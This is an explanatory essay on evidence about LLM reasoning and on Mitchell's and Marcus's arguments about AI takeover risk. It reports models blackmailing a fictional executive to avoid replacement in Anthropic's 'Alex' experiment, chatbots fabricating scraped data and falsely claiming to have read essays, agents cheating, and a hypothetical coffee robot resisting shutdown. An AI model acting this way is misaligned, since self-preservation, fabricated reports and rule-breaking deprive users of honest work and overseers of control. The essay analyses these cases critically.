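*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) had already offered another explanation for failures on altered alphabets. Using an unfamiliar alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list, and LLMs were bad at counting. Webb and his colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 used the code only to find the letters' positions and had to work out the rule itself. It did about as well as people.

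Trouble with counting may not explain all of the failures, because Lewis and Mitchell checked that their models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet. But the reply is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in many of the puzzles it had failed. These models are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current AI can do.

### ConceptARC and the reasons behind right answers

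A more recent test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles made of coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best entry in a 2024 contest solved 54% of a private set. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a comparable set, and 88% when it used more computation. o3 is a reasoning model, an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before answering.

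Mitchell's group used ConceptARC to study how such models get their answers. It contains 480 easier puzzles, each centred on one of sixteen ideas, such as "inside and outside". Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that people had scored 91% on these puzzles and GPT-4 25%.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models and asked each for its rule as well as its answer. (The team, which includes Mitchell, first posted the study as "Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?") The models saw the grids either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the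 examples in some other way, or was wrong. These are the results when the models could also run computer code:

| | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% (text) |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% (images) |

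The human score is lower than the earlier 91% because it counts only first attempts. Without code, o3 did slightly better on text, at 77.1%.

Claude answered one puzzle correctly using the wrong rule. The 
task was to pick out the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude's rule was to find the rarest colour numbers and take the second smallest. The rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary labels unrelated to position, so the rule could have failed if the researchers had numbered the colours differently.

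The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks in the table. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would rise to about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, and people also mentioned objects and shapes in their rules much more often than the models did. But people saw images while the models were given numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts.

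With images, the scores understated the models' abilities. o3 described the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, and Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often found the rule but got details wrong, such as the size of the grid. So Mitchell's distinction between performance and competence counts against sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

Models have improved quickly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, which could not have been in the models' training data. The team includes two members of Mitchell's group. The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger Alibaba model from the year before, got 10.5%. The team tested only models with downloadable weights, so that others could repeat the work, and the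 strongest commercial models may do better.

Each puzzle had ten test grids, and even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. If it had the same overall success rate but either applied a correct rule perfectly or failed every grid in a puzzle, the figure would be about 63%. So the model seems to have a reliable rule for some puzzles, while for many others it seems to have only part of a rule or to make mistakes in applying it.

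Mondorf and colleagues also examined the numbers inside the models as the models worked on the puzzles. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, produced similar patterns even when their rules were quite different. The patterns matched ideas like "inside and outside" much less closely. This is evidence that the models form abstractions, though not always the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind.

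### Powerful results by unhumanlike means

All these tests depend on asking a model something new, which is hard to do with today's largest models. In 2021 Mitchell discussed a program that mastered an Atari game but had to learn again when someone moved the paddle a few pixels. Quanta Magazine asked her in July 2026 whether AI was still so bad at transferring its skill. She replied that LLMs "in some sense" don't have to transfer anything, because their training covers nearly everything, and that she didn't know how to talk about transfer in such a case, especially in mathematics. Marcus's claim that models fail far from their training data is also hard to test, because outsiders rarely know what that data contains and can't easily tell whether a success counts against his claim.

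In the same interview, Mitchell described AI's solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which joined two areas of mathematics, as creative. She also wanted to know how many wrong approaches the model had tried first. Knowing this would help explain how the model works, but the solution is just as correct if the model tried thousands.

An LLM might therefore lack humanlike understanding and still be extremely capable. Mitchell and Krakauer raised this possibility. They cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a case of superhuman prediction that might count as a new form of understanding. They also mentioned the old complaint that physicists can calculate with quantum mechanics without understanding what the theory means. Engineers have still used it to build lasers and computer chips. In 2026 Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that AI systems can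 "greatly assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains" although their intelligence is not human.

Mitchell still has good reason to care about the difference, because a system that reasons in unfamiliar ways will also fail in ways that people struggle to predict, as Claude's rule about colour numbers would. In a footnote to her 2021 paper, she says that machines need humanlike knowledge if they are to work with us in our world. A machine could lack the knowledge it needs to work well with people and still outperform them at chemistry or programming.

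Unpredictable mistakes can limit what a system achieves on its own, because one unnoticed error can ruin a long project. They matter less when the system can catch them. Claude could check its proof with Lean, and an agent writing software can run the program to see whether it works. Mitchell's evidence gives more reason to expect failures in work such as advising a patient or running a school, where nobody can check each step so quickly.

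## From limited abilities to the risk of losing control

Mitchell's evidence about odd mistakes concerns what machines can do. Her doubt about a takeover also depends on a claim about what a very capable machine would do. She argues for that claim using the example of a machine that is told to fix climate change and decides to kill everyone.

### The machine told to fix climate change

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used a version of the example in a 2019 newspaper article. In his version, a climate-control system assigned to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels concludes that the human population should fall to zero. Mitchell replies that a superintelligent machine would know that nobody wanted this. Her objection also requires that a machine with this knowledge would not go ahead.

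Russell can accept that the machine would know what we want and still deny that it would stop, because it may not act on that knowledge. A con artist, for example, understands a victim's wishes and uses that understanding against the victim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the whole world to make them.

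Decision theory gives the separation an exact form. An idealised agent gives each possible action a the score

score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

adding up over every possible outcome o, and takes the action with the highest score. P(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks the outcome is if it takes the action, and U(o) is how much it values that outcome. Knowledge of human wishes belongs in P. It lets the machine predict that people will be horrified and will try to stop it. If U measures only carbon dioxide, their horror matters only as an obstacle, and a better understanding of people would help the machine hide its plan.

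Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from goals in this way. In her 2021 paper, she argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from the emotions and cultural biases that shape how people think and what they aim for. On this view, Bostrom and Russell have mistaken speculation about a superintelligence with an inhuman goal for a fact about intelligence.

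The formula fits LLMs badly, since no engineer writes down a U for an LLM, and a model that learns about people from their writing may also pick up some of their values. But Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, whose feelings and reasoning evolved together. She herself calls AI an alien intelligence and warns against attributing human qualities to it. If a machine can prove theorems without human common sense, it might also predict people without sharing their aims. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that such a combination is possible. Anyone who thinks a takeover is likely still has to show that training would tend to produce that combination.

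Russell wants engineers to build machines that aim at what people want and stay uncertain about what that is. Suppose such a machine calculates that a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to its owner. Acting at once has an expected value of −5, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner veto it, the result is worth +10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of +5. The machine therefore does best by leaving the decision to the owner, provided that the owner judges the plan correctly. Mitchell expects a very intelligent machine to respect what people mean, but Russell thinks someone has to design it to do so.

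### The Munk Debate

Mitchell and Russell argued opposite sides on a podcast from the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. Mitchell then appeared at the series' main event on 22 June 2023, which debated the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). She and LeCun opposed the motion. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it.

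Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Only 3% had changed their opinions by the end, according to The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023). If all of them moved to Mitchell's side, the final vote was about 64% to 36%. Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains votes, so she and LeCun could win even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

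The vote is weak evidence about the risk, and the motion was vague enough that the two sides could argue about different claims. "Poses" can mean that a disaster is possible or that it is likely, and the motion gave no date. A listener could agree with Mitchell that present harms deserve attention first and still vote for the motion, because it also covered distant threats.

### Blackmail as role-play

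By 2025 researchers had examples of bad behaviour from real systems, and Mitchell offered an explanation. Her column in the journal Science, *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (Mitchell, 2025), begins with a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website. Claude wrote a program and delivered perfectly formatted results, but it had invented all of them. In another case ChatGPT praised a writer's essays in detail and insisted that it had read every word, then finally admitted that it couldn't open them.

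Her most serious example is an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers told a model to play "Alex", an AI that reads a fictional company's emails and has the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the chief executive planned to replace Alex with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair that would end his marriage if exposed. The researchers tried this and related scenarios on several companies' models, and in nearly all the tests the models threatened the executive to prevent the shutdown.

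Mitchell does not think the models feared being shut down, and she gives two simpler causes for their behavior. The first is that models learn from human writing to play whatever part the prompt sets up, and science fiction is full of AIs that attack people to save themselves. Anthropic itself had noted that the prompt put the important facts close together, so a model might use the affair because, like Chekhov's gun, it seemed to be there to be used. The second cause is training on human ratings. People prefer helpful and agreeable answers, so models learn to flatter, and they sometimes invent results when they would otherwise disappoint the user. This explains the fake data better than it explains the blackmail.

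Anthropic later reached a similar conclusion about the blackmail. It attributed the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Some earlier models had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests. Anthropic trained newer models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test. If different stories can remove the behaviour, that supports Mitchell's explanation, though a zero on one well-known test doesn't show how the models behave elsewhere.

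Her explanation is less reassuring than it first seems. The Next Web points out that the executive receives the same letter whether the model wanted to survive or imitated a character who did. Role-play counts against premise 2, that AI will pursue goals of its own, if the apparent goal disappears when someone changes the prompt. But companies give agents standing instructions that may stay in place for months, and a model that plays one part consistently for that long will act very much as if it had a goal.

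Despite her doubts about superintelligence, Mitchell uses the same column to endorse the view that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, and says that AI must always remain under human control and supervision. She expects companies to resist such a limit because it conflicts with their commercial interests. Their resistance also weakens one of her replies to the climate example, that nobody would hand a machine the whole world's resources, because people could hand them over gradually, one useful agent at a time.

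### Marcus on extinction

Marcus relies more on what people would do to stop a superintelligent machine than on what it would want. In his post of 10 September 2026, he grants for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent, that they want to take over and that nobody unplugs them. He then asks how they would kill everyone. He writes that he has never seen a sophisticated answer, and that people who predict doom don't seem to know how war works.

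Marcus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares came closest. When he reviewed their book for the Times Literary Supplement in 2025, he told his own readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He values the book as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds it weakest where it describes how AI would wipe people out. Besides human resilience and dispersal, he cites genetic diversity, which makes it more likely that some people would survive an engineered disease.

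Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one can predict who will win without predicting how. A beginner playing a top chess program can be sure of losing but not know which moves will decide the game. The analogy is fair up to a point, but chess players start with equal pieces. A beginner with a full set would probably beat the best program if the program had only its king. People have a similar advantage over AI today because they control nearly all the resources, including the power stations and factories. But Marcus complains that we are rapidly giving unreliable machines more power over the world. If he is right, the advantage he counts on is shrinking.

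Marcus may well be right that machines are not trying to take over and won't be soon, but the standard argument for the risk of losing control doesn't assume a machine that craves power. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever it feels about being switched off. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The unreliability Marcus emphasises is a reason to think that present systems don't pursue their tasks that single-mindedly, but to answer the argument he would have to show that future systems won't either.

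### "Incorrigible AI" and the pause

Marcus wrote on 9 September 2026, "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". The first part is about extinction. The second comes after a list of catastrophes that would leave most people alive: pathogens made with AI, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He gives no number for either probability. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, thinks nobody has a framework for such numbers.

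Marcus wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, what he calls "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that we cannot trust or align with human values. In AI safety research, however, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. A chatbot that invents court cases is incorrigible in Marcus's sense even if it switches off on command, so when he calls current AI incorrigible, he isn't saying that it resists shutdown.

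His pause would last until developers can ensure that their systems are reliable and trustworthy. He sees no reason for a permanent ban, even on superintelligence. But he doesn't say how reliable the systems must be. Without a threshold, a company could declare the condition met after a small improvement, and a critic could say that no system will ever meet it.

Marcus was optimistic when he testified to the Senate in 2023, but nothing substantial has come to a vote since. He says he has lost faith in the government, so he has fallen back on the boycott. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying it is time to make a deal with China. He also quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who says companies using this excuse had better be very sure that China would build the same thing. A boycott could reduce the companies' income, but it would do little about the models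 they use internally.

Marcus blames the people who warn of extinction for part of the problem. In his post of 10 September, he argues that a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. That is difficult to verify, because the companies' growing sales also gave investors a reason to put in money. The people he criticises often share his aims. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, also call for development to stop, though for longer and for a different reason.

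### From 2023 to 2026

Marcus's diagnosis has changed little since his March 2023 essay on why AI risk is not the same as AGI risk. That spring he warned about AutoGPT, an early program for running AI agents, which he thought wrote code without understanding security. He told CTech (2023) that it was "a disaster waiting to happen". In October 2026 he applied the same worry to far more capable systems when he demanded that companies recall agents with internet access.

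In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later he declined to sign a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he asked why people who believed in such a risk were working on the technology at all. At the time he hoped for new institutions, and in his TED talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) called for a global non-profit body to regulate AI. That hope had faded by the time of the boycott.

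Mitchell did not sign the pause letter. She told Riley she worries that talk of "devious" and "scheming" machines misleads politicians, who then base policy on it. In the Santa Fe Institute interview, she asked whether society should spend heavily on preventing a far-fetched scenario when AI already causes known harms. Her example was a California bill to regulate AI, which she thought owed much to fears about human extinction. She said the state's governor vetoed it partly because he found its assumptions too speculative. But the bill also covered large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a risk that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

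Marcus and Mitchell's views are closest on agents. Marcus wants to keep untrustworthy AI off the internet until it improves. Mitchell is the calmer of the two, but she asks for a more lasting restriction, that AI always stay under human supervision.

### Whether losing control requires general intelligence

Both critics doubt that AGI is near, but loss of control could come before AGI. People have already lost control, for a while, of a program that understood nothing. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that spread from computer to computer across the early internet. A design flaw made it copy itself far more often than he intended, which severely slowed thousands of machines. A friend posted instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the message.

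People recovered within days. They recovered faster from the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic five-second halt in one futures market helped stop the fall, and prices soon rebounded. Simple programs can therefore escape control for a time, but the loss lasts only if something keeps people from regaining control.

One way a system might escape human control is by defeating people's attempts to control it. This might take only a few skills, such as breaking into computers and spreading copies of itself, and a system could have those without matching people at everything. If the report about the German website is right, OpenAI's agents already have some skill at breaking into computers.

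Such skill might not stop people from regaining control, because, as Marcus says, they would fight back. It also would not show that a system has a drive for power, since a system can be good at attacking targets that people choose for it.

Unreliable systems can cause trouble without any special skill at attack. AI often does things its developers didn't intend, and it cheats fairly often, as Marshall writes in Talking Points Memo. Even if an agent had only a 1% chance of cheating on each task, independent of the others, it would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks.

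Cheating is not in itself a bid for power either, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no goal beyond that task. Such an agent resembles the coffee robot in putting the result ahead of a restriction. But the robot would also have to resist being switched off, which a cheating rate doesn't measure.

A highly capable model that hardly ever cheats could still be dangerous if someone removed its safeguards and told it to attack. It would be obeying its user, but everyone else might be unable to stop it.

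People could also lose control without any attack. If a bank lets AI agents run its payments and dismisses the staff who knew how to do it, it can still switch the agents off, but only by stopping the payments. Weizenbaum's fear, which Mitchell shares, could come true this way even if the agents were only good enough for the bank to stop keeping a backup.
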